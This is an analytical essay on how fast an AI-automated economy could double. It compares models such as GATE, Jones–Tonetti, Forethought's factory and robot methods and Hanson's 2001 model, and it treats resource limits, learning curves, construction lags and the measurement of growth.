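*GATE*, Epoch AI's simulation model, produces much higher growth than Latham-Proença's interpolation at the same level of automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that with GATE's default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50–70% of tasks. Latham-Proença's interpolation gives 5% growth when machines have taken over 30% of human tasks, and 8–11% at 50–70%.

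One reason is that AI workers multiply much faster in *GATE* than machines do in the task model. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the computing power needed to produce one worker's output. Investment in chips, better chips and better software all increase that number. In the default settings, chips initially deliver 27.5% more computing per dollar each year and software efficiency improves by 70% a year, so a dollar buys more than twice as much effective computing as the year before. Latham-Proença's calculation has no separate stock of computing that improves this way.

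In the model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output.

Growth in *GATE* includes the one-time gain from sending a flood of digital workers into newly automated tasks while people move to the others. That gain has a ceiling, because the tasks are complements and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. With the default settings, an unlimited number of digital workers could raise the combined output of all tasks to at most

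(1 − f)^(−2.54)

times what people would produce alone, where f is now the fraction of tasks that AI can do. The ceiling is 2.5 times at 30% automation and 5.8 times at 50%. If ordinary capital grows in proportion, total output has the same ceiling.

An economy growing 20% a year would reach 2.5 times its original size in five years. To keep growing at that pace, it would have to automate more tasks. *GATE* therefore gives faster growth than Latham-Proença's calculation while automation advances, but a more abrupt slowdown if automation stalls.

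The ceiling is sensitive to how easily one task can replace another. The default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, drawn from the same range of estimates, 0.45 to 0.87, that Erdil and Besiroglu cite. Those estimates describe how firms substitute capital for labour rather than one task for another. At the lowest elasticity the model allows, about 0.17, AI that could do 30% of tasks would raise output by at most 53%.

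Potlogea and Ho consider the model's 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely and don't treat the default results as a forecast. They test three changes that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure whether AI can ever do more than 30% of tasks, and workers can't move out of automated tasks. With all three changes, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, still about twice the 6.3% from the interpolation.

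The investment figures are a reason to doubt that growth would be as fast as the model predicts. The first two of these changes lower initial AI investment only from 24% to 15% of world output, which is still far more than anyone was spending in 2025. To explain the gap, Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, but also that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. It leaves out the robots needed for manual work and the time firms take to adopt new technology. It also leaves out technical progress outside AI, which would make growth faster.

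Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, also treat tasks as complements but find a far slower acceleration. In their simulation, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than if growth had stayed constant, and 19% higher in 2060. Annual growth rises to at least 5%, but this takes decades.

The two models differ mostly in how quickly machines take over tasks. *GATE* ties automation to computing power, which grows through a very large investment programme. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to the past 70 years of US automation. They estimated how many tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT. They call this the weak point of the paper and warn that the numbers will probably change.

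In one scenario, a small set of tasks is always left to people, so long-run growth falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks. But for the next 75 years, output per person is about the same as in the scenario where machines eventually do everything. If that is right, the pace of automation matters more for forecasts of this century than whether it ever reaches 100%.

The type of work left to people also matters. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Growing food and producing energy are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts are probably supplementary. The input-output calculation implies that the only bottlenecks to growth of the capital stock are in the industries that make machines and buildings and in their suppliers.

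### Fixed resources

Machines can't produce more land or ore deposits. To allow for this, we can give natural resources an exponent φ in the production function, equal to their share of income, and give capital the remaining 1 − φ. Output per unit of capital then falls as capital grows, and each doubling of capital multiplies both A and gross growth by

2^(−φ).

The table applies this to the worked plant, which starts with an A of 0.5 and 10% depreciation and reinvests everything.

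| Resource share, φ | Fall in A per doubling | A after ten doublings | Doubling time by then | Doublings until growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.50 | 1.7 years | no limit |
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.35 | 2.7 years | 46 |
| 0.10 | 7% | 0.25 | 4.6 years | 23 |
| 0.20 | 13% | 0.13 | 28 years | 12 |
| 0.30 | 19% | not reached | not reached | 8 |

Trammell and Korinek put today's resource share below 5% and say it isn't rising appreciably. *GATE* omits fixed resources by default but lets users choose a share of up to 30%. At a 5% share, resources would hardly affect the first few doublings.

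Technical progress could offset the decline. If technology raises the output from given inputs by a constant percentage each year, growth eventually settles at that percentage divided by φ. With a φ of 0.05, progress of 1% a year would eventually sustain growth of 20% a year. In an ordinary economy, where capital's exponent is a third, the same progress would sustain growth of only 1.5%.

The formula assumes that machines can partly substitute for resources, so that the resource share stays constant. If they can't, the share rises towards 100% as resources become scarce, and growth stops sooner. Trammell and Korinek consider such a hard limit unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. Energy use could therefore double about 12 times, which would take about 12 years if it doubled every year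 along with the economy.

### Worse ores and scarcer fuel

*Part 1* estimates the effect of depletion industry by industry. As miners exhaust the best deposits, they need more equipment to extract each ton, so *Part 1* multiplies the capital requirements of mining, oil and gas and recalculates the maximum growth rate. The table includes the cost of robots and computing and assumes that plants run around the clock except for maintenance.

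| Capital needed per unit of output | Growth if only oil and gas need more | Growth if all mining and fuels need more | Doubling time, all mining and fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.79 | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Twice as much | 0.73 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Five times | 0.58 | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Ten times | 0.41 | 0.32 | 26 months |
| Twenty times | 0.23 | 0.17 | 50 months |

Metals contribute little to the decline. An economy ten times as large would need only about 1.4 times as much capital per ton of iron ore, because the richest ores contain just twice as much iron as the poorest. Copper is a tighter constraint. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would require mining roughly another 800 million tons, about as much as people have mined so far. That would lower the copper content of the ore from about 0.5% to 0.37%, so miners would need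 about 1.4 times as much capital per ton of metal.

When the economy is ten times its present size, the copper content falls to about 0.15% and the multiplier rises to 3.3. Below about 0.1%, most of the copper is bound in ordinary rock, and extracting it might take hundreds of times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most electrical uses before then, though the components would be somewhat bulkier. *Part 1* estimates that scarcer metals would lower growth by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

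Oil is a much greater problem. People have extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and 1,500 billion barrels remain. Building a second copy of today's capital stock by current methods would use 700–1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned in the process. An economy five times as large would need more oil than remains. Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

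The 2^(−φ) formula therefore doesn't describe fossil fuels well. If all mining and fuel industries needed twice as much capital after one doubling of the economy, the drop in growth from 0.79 to 0.70 would correspond to a φ of about 0.16, assuming 10% depreciation. That is over three times the resource share of income. For oil and gas alone, φ would be about 0.10.

The decline wouldn't continue indefinitely, because the economy can switch to other energy sources. With projected 2030 costs, *Part 1* puts maximum growth at 0.50 a year with nuclear energy and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. If oil and gas needed ten times today's capital, growth with them would be only 0.41, so an economy growing as fast as possible would have switched by then.

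The summary of *Part 1* uses the 0.70 figure to cover both worse ores and the move away from fossil fuels. This figure is optimistic compared with the paper's own estimates for solar with storage and nuclear power. At 2030 costs, solar without storage (0.68) and wind (0.65) come closer, but neither figure includes the storage or backup needed when there is no sun or wind. Using 0.45 instead of 0.70 lengthens the doubling time from 12 to 18 months, before allowing for construction lags.

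### Learning curves and infinite growth

Experience usually raises A by making products cheaper. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that the cost of a robot falls by 20% each time production doubles, as happened with solar power. Estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. At 20%, the price of a humanoid would halve about every three doublings, falling from $100,000 to about $10,000 after ten.

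Forethought collects similar estimates and expects one to five doublings per halving of cost. The estimates are three doublings for the aggregate economy, 1–2.5 for hardware industries and 1–10 for chemicals. The only estimate specifically for robots is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data.

If halving the cost of machines doubles the growth rate, and cost halves every n doublings, the growth rate is

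g = g₀ × x^(1/n),

where g₀ is the starting growth rate and x is the number of machines relative to the start. The time it takes to reach x is

t = (n/g₀) × (1 − x^(−1/n)).

As x grows without limit, the last bracket approaches 1, so the number of machines becomes infinite after n/g₀ years. If the doubling time starts at one year, g₀ is 0.693 per year. If cost halves every three doublings, n is 3 and this happens after 3/0.693 = 4.3 years.

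| Doublings completed | Machines relative to start | Time elapsed | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 months |
| 3 | 8 | 2.2 years | 6 months |
| 6 | 64 | 3.2 years | 3 months |
| 9 | 512 | 3.8 years | 6 weeks |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 4.3 years | 9 hours |

The projected economy would become infinitely large a day and a half after the thirtieth doubling. Slower learning only delays this. It takes 7.2 years if cost halves every five doublings, and about 20 years if cost falls by 5% per doubling, the lowest rate that Todd mentions. No physical economy can become infinitely large, so the learning curve, or the link between cost and growth, must break down first.

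Forethought estimates that sunlight could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have built. Extrapolated that far, its curves imply doubling times of anywhere from a few days to less than a second. Forethought instead bases its estimate of the maximum speed on animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

The cost of materials would stop the learning curve long before it reached a billion doublings a year. Todd notes that a humanoid uses about a tenth of the materials in a car, and estimates that its price could eventually fall to $1,000, or $2,000 if parts for fine movement remain hard to make. A fall from $100,000 to $2,000 takes 5.6 halvings of price, or about 18 doublings of production at Todd's learning rate.

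Robots' small share of the capital stock is a more immediate limit. At current plant hours, even free robots and computing would raise the growth rate in *Part 1* only from 0.56 to 0.61, so cheaper robots alone can't double growth. Construction, machine tools and power generation would have to become cheaper at the same pace, and Forethought acknowledges that any type of capital with slower learning could hold back the rest.

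Construction lags also reduce how much falling costs shorten the doubling time. If new capital took three months to start producing, the doubling time after nine doublings would be three months instead of six weeks.

The evidence for learning across the whole economy is limited. Forethought's figure of three doublings comes from Bloom and colleagues, who measured how technology responds to research effort, not to production. Using it for robots assumes that research grows as fast as the robot population. The Foundation for American Innovation expects the return on research to shrink towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. Trammell and Korinek cite another estimate that is nearly twice as high because it accounts for a fall in researchers' average ability as their numbers grew, which wouldn't happen with copies of the best AI researcher.

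US history doesn't show the capital savings that this argument needs. Industry has gained enormous experience since 1947, yet the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved. Trammell and Korinek give a reason to expect a change. When labour is scarce, it is more profitable to invent technology that makes workers more productive, but once machines can do the work, it is more profitable to make capital more productive. Past learning rates for whole industries may therefore overstate or understate future ones.

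For a short forecast, we can combine learning with the effects of fixed resources and unautomated tasks. If effective labour stays roughly constant, each doubling of capital multiplies gross growth by about

2^(1/n − φ − (1 − f)).

Suppose φ is 0.05 and people still do 15% of tasks. If cost halves every three doublings throughout the economy, gross growth rises by 10% per doubling and is about a third higher after three doublings. If cost halves only every ten doublings, gross growth falls by 7% per doubling and is about a fifth lower after three doublings.

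## How long the first doubling takes from today's economy

A maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already makes the right mix of machinery, metals and buildings. The US economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, so its capital goods industries, which are small today, would have to grow first. A maximum rate of 0.6 a year therefore doesn't mean that output would double 14 months after machines became able to do every job.

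### A simple model

Suppose investors set up an automated sector alongside the existing economy. The sector reinvests everything it produces, so its capital, K, grows at the maximum rate, λ, after depreciation. The existing economy keeps producing Y a year and supplies a fraction f of that as new machinery and buildings for the automated sector:

change in capital = λK + fY.

If the sector starts with nothing, after t years it has

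K = (fY/λ) × (e^(λt) − 1).

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the existing economy. If it takes k dollars of capital to produce a dollar a year, this happens when K = kY, which is after

t = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λk/f) years.

With λ = 0.6, k = 3 and f = 13%, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. In a $20 trillion economy, investors would put $2.6 trillion a year into the automated sector. The sector would have $3.6 trillion of capital after one year, $22 trillion after three and $60 trillion after four and a half. Investors would supply less than $12 trillion of that, and the sector would build the rest.

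The size of the outside investment therefore matters less than one might expect. Halving f delays the first doubling by at most 14 months, which is the automated sector's doubling time. If investors divert only 0.1% of output, the first doubling takes 12.5 years. Part 2 of Binder's series, which uses this model, gives about five years for a 13% share and about twelve for 0.1%.

Part 2 treats 13% as a rough upper limit on the share of GDP that can be diverted, because Americans spend that share on structures, equipment and housing, and automated factories would have little use for most of the other things the economy makes. Even 13% is generous, since much of this spending replaces worn-out capital. Diverting all of it would shrink the existing economy, which the model assumes stays the same size. If 5% of GDP is diverted, the first doubling takes six years.

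### Whether the inputs fit together

The values k = 3 and λ = 0.6 can't both describe the automated sector. With k = 3, A is 0.33, so a sector with 10% depreciation would grow at only 0.23 a year even if it reinvested all its output. To grow at 0.6, it would need A = 0.7, or k = 1.4.

| Share of output diverted | λ = 0.6, k = 3 | λ = 0.6, k = 1.4 | λ = 0.23, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 3.4 years | 7.9 years |
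| 5% | 6.0 years | 4.8 years | 11.6 years |
| 1% | 8.7 years | 7.4 years | 18.3 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 11.3 years | 28.1 years |

A k of 3 is roughly right for today's whole economy, including its homes, shops and offices. Part 2 puts all US fixed assets at about $50 trillion, whereas *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* counts only the $34 trillion that industry uses. An automated sector needs no homes and can concentrate on goods that take less capital to make.

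The middle column therefore gives the consistent estimate of when the automated sector's output would match the existing economy's. The first column gives the time until the automated sector has as much capital as the existing economy. The last column would apply if the automated sector had to own today's mix of capital, including homes.

With a k of 1.4 and 13% of output diverted, total output doubles in 3.4 years and quadruples in 5.1. The second doubling takes only 1.7 years because the automated sector already makes up half the economy when it begins.

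### The transition industry by industry

Part 2 also models the transition in detail, using US tables with 71 industries. At every moment, a planner decides how much each industry produces, up to the capacity of its plant, and which industries get new plant. The economy can't use more of any good than it makes, and people keep consuming exactly what they consume today.

The planner aims for the largest possible economy with the fastest-growing mix of industries, but other long-term goals would lead to much the same path. This follows from the turnpike theorem, which Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow described in 1958. Over a long enough period, the quickest way to get more of almost any good is to build up the fastest-growing mix first and switch to the desired good near the end.

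Machinery and primary metals double within months because the economy starts with so little of them. Utilities, which supply electricity and gas, are the slowest of the important industries. They are already large, so redirecting resources to them helps less, and power stations need a lot of capital. Part 2 uses utility output to measure the economy's size, since every industry needs energy. The table gives doubling times starting from full automation and assumes no construction lags.

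| Energy output | Free labour, current plant hours | Robots and computing at central cost, current hours | Same costs, around the clock with maintenance stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |
| Doubling time at maximum growth | 1.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |

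The simple model comes fairly close to these results if k is consistent with λ. For the two cases that include the cost of robots, it gives 3.8 years at current hours and 2.9 years around the clock, compared with 4.3 and 2.4 in the table.

Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for their components would save a few months at most, even if builders could recover everything. People still use most of this capital, and much of the surplus is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

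### Adding construction lags and consumption

In the next table, all capital has the same construction lag, and the economy can invest only a limited share of GDP. Plants run around the clock except for maintenance. Each cell gives the time to the first doubling of energy output, followed by the additional time to the second.

| Maximum share invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
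| Above 70% | 2.4 + 1.4 years | 4.1 + 1.9 years | 5.6 + 2.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6 + 1.9 years | 4.3 + 2.3 years | 5.8 + 2.6 years |
| 30% | 3.8 + 2.8 years | 5.3 + 3.2 years | 6.7 + more than 3.3 years |

Part 2 gives four to five years as the most plausible range for the first doubling. Binder later summarises the result as electricity doubling in about four years and doubling again in another two. The second doubling takes about half as long as the first if the economy invests at least half its output, but closer to two-thirds as long if it invests 30%.

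A half-year lag delays the first doubling by 1.5 to 1.7 years, about three times its own length, probably because the waits add up along the supply chain. The economy needs machine tools to equip turbine factories, and turbines to equip power stations.

Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the capital-goods industries can't expand fast enough to use the extra investment. Saving therefore matters less for the first doubling than for later growth. In the worked example of a plant with an A of 0.5, cutting the reinvested share from all to half almost tripled the doubling time. For the first doubling, with a half-year lag, the same cut adds about two months.

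The estimate depends more on plants running around the clock. At current operating hours, the first doubling takes more than four years even without a lag. If a half-year lag added as much time as it does in the table, the total would be about six years.

### The model's assumptions

The model assumes that machines can do every job from the first day. The first doubling requires less than that, because people whose jobs machines take over can do the remaining work. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. By the same arithmetic, output could double even if people still had to do half the tasks, provided they could move to the jobs where employers needed them.

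The planner is a more optimistic assumption, because it knows years in advance how many power stations the economy will need and builds the factories for their parts in time. Real investors would have to guess, and many would wait until they saw automated factories making money. On the other hand, the model starts from the economy of 2017. By the time machines can do every job, investment in AI will probably have shifted production towards capital goods, which would shorten the transition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also expects a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots, and so places part of the build-up before the point at which growth sustains itself.

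Keeping consumption at today's level is unrealistic for more than a year or two. In the around-the-clock case without lags, it would mean investing more than 60% of output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. The 30% and 50% rows in the table are more realistic because consumption grows with the economy.

### How fast production has scaled up before

Robot production gives some idea of how quickly the first stage could go. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates current output and recent growth for five types of robot.

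| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is a poor guide because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Four-legged robots already do useful inspection and security work, so their ten-month doubling time is better evidence.

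Denain and Rivière look at wartime production to see what a sudden surge in demand might do. US fighter plane output was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. Soviet tank output growth rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. They conclude that a similar surge would cut doubling times to 5–8 months for four-legged robots and 10–16 months for the mature types. Applying the two multipliers directly to the trends in the table gives a wider range of 8–20 months for the mature types.

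War production is better evidence for machinery than for energy. Governments could convert car factories to make tanks and planes, but an economy trying to double its energy supply has no comparable stock of idle power stations to convert. Building an industry from scratch also took longer than converting one. The United States needed four years to create a synthetic rubber industry, despite wartime urgency and heavy government funding.

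The time it takes to build new factories sets a minimum delay. According to Denain and Rivière, factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China, and 6 to 9 at best, but more than two years in most Western countries. Converting a US car plant takes 6 to 10 months. A two-year build has an effective lag of about a year. Averaging that with the lag for equipment, which arrives within weeks, gives about half a year for capital as a whole, so the half-year column doesn't require Chinese building speeds. Power stations are a bigger concern because they can take much longer to build and the model measures energy output.

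Components would also limit robot production at first. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 *reducers*, gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. Manufacturers make about 3 million of one type a year, and each humanoid uses six, so current supply would support at most 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million would be plausible.

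Part 2 cites this research to support its projection that the United States will have 20 million robots after about four years, but the support is weaker than it looks. If world production reached 5–10 million a year by the end of 2030 and then doubled in a year, there would be roughly 12–22 million humanoids worldwide four years after the surge. To reach 20 million, the United States would need nearly all of them, or a large number of other robots. However, the production estimates assume that people run the factories. Robots building robots could speed up the later years considerably.

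### What it means for the economy to double

In the industry-by-industry model, machinery output doubles within months and energy output within years, while consumption may stay at today's level. Forecasters therefore need to specify what they are measuring when they predict that "the economy" will double.

GDP growth depends on which year's prices are used to measure it. Suppose an economy makes $1 trillion of machinery and $19 trillion of everything else. Machinery output then rises 16-fold, the price of machinery falls by three-quarters and nothing else changes. At the old prices, total output rises from $20 trillion to $35 trillion, or by 75%. At the new prices, it rises from $19.25 trillion to $23 trillion, or by 19%.

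This problem is common because the goods whose output grows fastest tend to become cheaper. Landefeld and Parker, in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, explain how the US accounts deal with it. BEA calculates growth between each pair of neighbouring years at both years' prices, takes the geometric mean of the two growth ratios, and multiplies the yearly results together. In the example, this gives growth of about 32% if the price of machinery falls steadily as output rises. The older method, which valued every year's output at one year's prices, exaggerated the fall in US output after the Second World War because it valued weapons at later, higher prices.

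Chaining gives a more accurate average, but the 32% figure is still a poor guide to an economy with 16 times as much machinery. Prices might also rise before falling. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction at first, and human workers might move into factories in large numbers while the boom lasts.

The AI sector's doubling time already depends heavily on what is measured. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, computing capacity by over 200%, and AI output adjusted for quality by over 2,000%. These rates imply doubling times of less than ten months, less than eight months and less than three months, respectively.

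In Epoch AI's interview *Economics of AI*, the economist Trammell argues that no single number can capture growth when new kinds of goods appear. If people could consume only horses, doubling the number of horses would double any ordinary measure of consumption, yet no number of horses would give them the living standards of a middle-class American today. Likewise, an automated economy that made vast quantities of existing goods could have enormous measured growth but much smaller gains in well-being.

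Physical measures avoid the problem of prices, but they measure different things. Machinery output is a better guide to how quickly a country could make weapons, and consumption per person is a better guide to how quickly its people become richer. Energy output is a reasonable measure of industrial scale, although it would understate growth if factories became more efficient. People could check a forecast that electricity generation will double within five years of full automation, but to check a forecast that "the economy" will double, they would need to know which prices to use.

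## Checking published estimates

A published doubling time may be a payback period, a maximum growth rate or a forecast, and the headline often doesn't make clear which. Five checks are usually enough to find out and convert the estimate to common units.

1. Identify what doubles, and list everything that the capital cost, c, includes. If c leaves out the buildings and tools that a robot works with, the result holds only while robots can take over existing workplaces.
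2. Check whether v is wages saved, sales or value added, and subtract any running costs. Dividing c by v gives the payback period in years, and dividing v by c gives A.
3. Note the values of δ, s and the construction lag. An estimate that doesn't mention them has in effect set depreciation and the lag to zero and s to 100%.
4. If the stated doubling time is really a payback period, P, convert it with g = s/P − δ and T = 0.693/g, and then apply the lag.
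5. List the prices that the estimate holds fixed, especially the wage that a machine saves and the price of the next machine. List any improvements in technology that it assumes.

### Forethought's factory method

Forethought estimates the initial doubling time of robots in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and abundant AI to run it. The factory method uses official data for 2022, when US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value added with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Forethought's text has "billion" instead of "trillion", but the ratio is the same.) From this ratio, Forethought concludes that robots could double in about two years.

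The ratio is a payback period of 2.1 years. If owners reinvest continuously and nothing wears out, the capital doubles in 1.4 years, and 10% depreciation raises that to 1.8. Forethought's figure is nearly right because leaving out depreciation offsets most of the error from treating the payback period as the doubling time.

The capital figure in Forethought's estimate leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers. The estimate also averages in makers of food and medicine, whose output can't become factories. The input-output calculation in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* corrects for both flaws and gives a doubling time of 1.2 years at current plant hours, so together the flaws don't seem to make Forethought's estimate too optimistic.

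Forethought then adjusts the two-year figure for labour, night work, construction time and better management, and arrives at "roughly 1 year or less". The table shows the effect of adding the same adjustments one at a time, with full reinvestment, so each row includes the changes above it.

| Step | A | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Payback period read as doubling time | 0.48 | 2.1 years |
| Continuous reinvestment | 0.48 | 1.4 years |
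| 10% depreciation | 0.48 | 1.8 years |
| Robots and computing replace workers | 0.46 | 1.9 years |
| Plants run around the clock, with maintenance stops | 0.63 | 1.3 years |
| Better management | 0.68 | 1.2 years |
| Half-year construction lag | 0.68 | 1.6 years |

Forethought puts human labour at very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and expects robots to cost less. If factories still had to pay half their value added in wages, and workers spent it all, the doubling time would be 4.9 years. An automated factory can reinvest that half, and the only cost is the capital that replaces the workers. At the earlier figure of 15 cents of robots and computing per dollar of yearly wages, that capital adds about a month to the doubling time.

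*Night work.* Forethought expects day-and-night operation to outweigh the cost of labour, and it does, but mainly because robots are cheap. In *Part 1*, running plants around the clock with maintenance stops raises growth from 0.56 to 0.79 a year, equivalent to about 35% more output per unit of capital. That is far less than one might expect from a threefold increase in hours, and it would not offset wages if they took half of value added. If plants never stopped, output per unit of capital would roughly double.

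The adjustment for better management matters most. Forethought expects superhuman AI managers to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. It estimates that AI direction could make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Multiplying these gives a factor of six, which Forethought reduces because new factories are hard to build quickly.

The evidence in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests a much smaller gain. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from management, research, computing and workers' education, which AI could improve. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. Binder assumes that half of the achievable gain would come from saving labour, which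 has little value once robots are cheap. That leaves about 8% more output per unit of capital.

The 8% comes from differences between existing plants, so it is weak evidence of what a superhuman manager could do with a plant designed from scratch. But Forethought's multipliers also come from differences between existing workers and firms, and higher output per worker doesn't necessarily mean higher output per machine. With a half-year lag, better management would have to raise output per unit of capital by about 80% to achieve a one-year doubling time.

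### Forethought's robot method

The second method compares a $100,000 humanoid robot with the $240,000 of work it could do in a year, which gives the five-month payback period mentioned earlier. With continuous reinvestment and 10% depreciation, such robots would double in about three and a half months.

The $240,000 figure assumes that a robot works three times as many hours as a manual worker who earns $40,000 a year and produces twice as much per hour. The assumption about hours is cautious, since a year has more than four times as many hours as a full-time employee works. There is less support for the doubled hourly output, which comes from a study in which workers one standard deviation above the median were twice as productive. Elsewhere, Forethought cites two studies, one of them on mostly manual jobs, in which even three standard deviations above average corresponds to only 1.6 to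 1.9 times average productivity. A robot that worked every hour of the year at ordinary productivity would earn $175,000 and pay back its cost in seven months.

Forethought lengthens its estimate to allow for the cost of building new robot factories. It argues that a two-year doubling time is feasible because a robot earns six times as much in two years as in five months, while factory costs rise only fivefold. Two years is 4.8 times as long as five months, so on this reasoning the robot would earn slightly too little to cover the increase. The comparison also applies the fivefold increase to the robot's whole price, although only part of that price pays for factories.

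The earlier write-off correction handles this more precisely. Suppose the factory has $100,000 of capital for each robot it makes per year, and the manufacturer writes it off over ten years. Then $10,000 of the robot's price pays for the factory, and the full cost is $90,000 + $100,000 × (g + δ). With 10% depreciation, the robots double in eight months. If the robot's whole $100,000 price paid for factories, the robots would double in 1.8 years. Forethought doesn't estimate how much capital robot makers and their suppliers need, so its method can't narrow this range.

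Forethought also expects large cost penalties for building quickly, because a five-month doubling time would require building factories in weeks instead of one to two years. The lag equation gives a smaller effect, since owners can start factories before they need them. A half-year effective lag on the factories raises the eight-month doubling time to nine months and the 1.8-year one to two years.

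Forethought suggests that AI could halve the doubling time if human cognitive work now makes up half the cost of a robot. But in the eight-month case, cutting $50,000 from the robot's cost shortens the doubling time only to about six and a half months, unless the factories also become cheaper.

None of these corrections adds the cost of the workplace where the robot earns its $240,000. The factory method includes that cost, which supports Forethought's decision to give the robot method less weight.

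### Inconsistencies in Forethought's results

A table in the appendix to Forethought's paper summarises the two methods but inverts both formulas. It defines the doubling time as value added divided by capital for factories, and as a worker's wage divided by a robot's cost for robots. As written, these formulas would give about six months for factories and 2.4 years for robots. The calculations in the text use the correct formulas, so the error doesn't affect the results.

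The stated conclusions also vary. The table gives about one year for both methods. The text on the robot method gives five months, then one to two years, then a year or less. The appendix then lists reasons why doubling could be faster in practice, such as people helping to build the first robots and existing factories switching to making them. Yet it concludes that doubling times are likely to be "on the order of a few years". It does mention that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

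Forethought calls the paper a rough research note, and its main text says only that the doubling time might be on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade. The recalculated doubling time of 1.6 years supports that statement, but not the figure of "1 year or less".

### Hanson's falling computer prices

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar doubling time more than two decades earlier by a different route. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), uses a Cobb-Douglas production function with three inputs: labour, computers and all other capital. At first people do all the labour. Once computers are cheap enough, machines can replace them, and investors build as many as they find profitable. Output then grows steadily at

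g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ).

Here, a is the growth of general technology, h is the growth of the human population and p is the rate at which computers become cheaper. The exponents on labour, other capital and computers are α, β and γ.

Hanson sets a to 1% and h to 1.5%, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years, so p is 34.7%. The exponents are 0.25 for labour (α), 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers (γ). Before machine intelligence, the numerator is 2.07% and the denominator is 0.48, so growth is 4.3% a year and output doubles every 16 years. Once machines do the labour, labour's exponent is added to that of computers, so α falls to 0 and γ rises to 0.27. Growth is then 10.4%/0.23, or 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

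If p is zero, so that computer prices stay constant, growth with machine intelligence is only 1%/0.23, or 4.3% a year, and the doubling time returns to 16 years. If general technology also stopped improving, growth would eventually stop.

Machines alone can't sustain growth in this model because the exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every kind of capital raises output by only 71%. Hanson chose these diminishing returns to be conservative. Raising all three exponents by 20%, and lowering a to keep growth before machine intelligence the same, cuts the 18-month doubling time to less than six months. If the exponents added up to 1, the model would behave like an AK model and growth could continue without falling prices.

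Hanson leaves out depreciation and construction lags, but adding them would lower the amount of capital without changing the long-run growth rate. The price level of a machine worker doesn't affect that rate either, because only the price's yearly fall appears in the formula. The price level does help determine when machines start to replace people.

*Part 1* estimates a doubling time of about a year and cites Hanson among the estimates in line with it. Hanson's estimate only weakly supports this figure, because *Part 1* holds technology fixed and gets its growth from constant returns to capital, while Hanson assumes diminishing returns and gets nearly all the growth from better technology.

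The assumption about prices still looks reasonable for chips, since Forethought reports that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. The assumption is harder to defend for robots, which also need motors, metal and batteries. Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If the price of machine labour halved only every four years, Hanson's doubling time would be 2.8 years.

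Hanson also tests two changes to the model. If some jobs remain exclusively human, with an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time rises from 18 to 27 months. If technology improves through production experience rather than at a fixed pace, the doubling time becomes very sensitive to the human exponent. Lowering that exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit.

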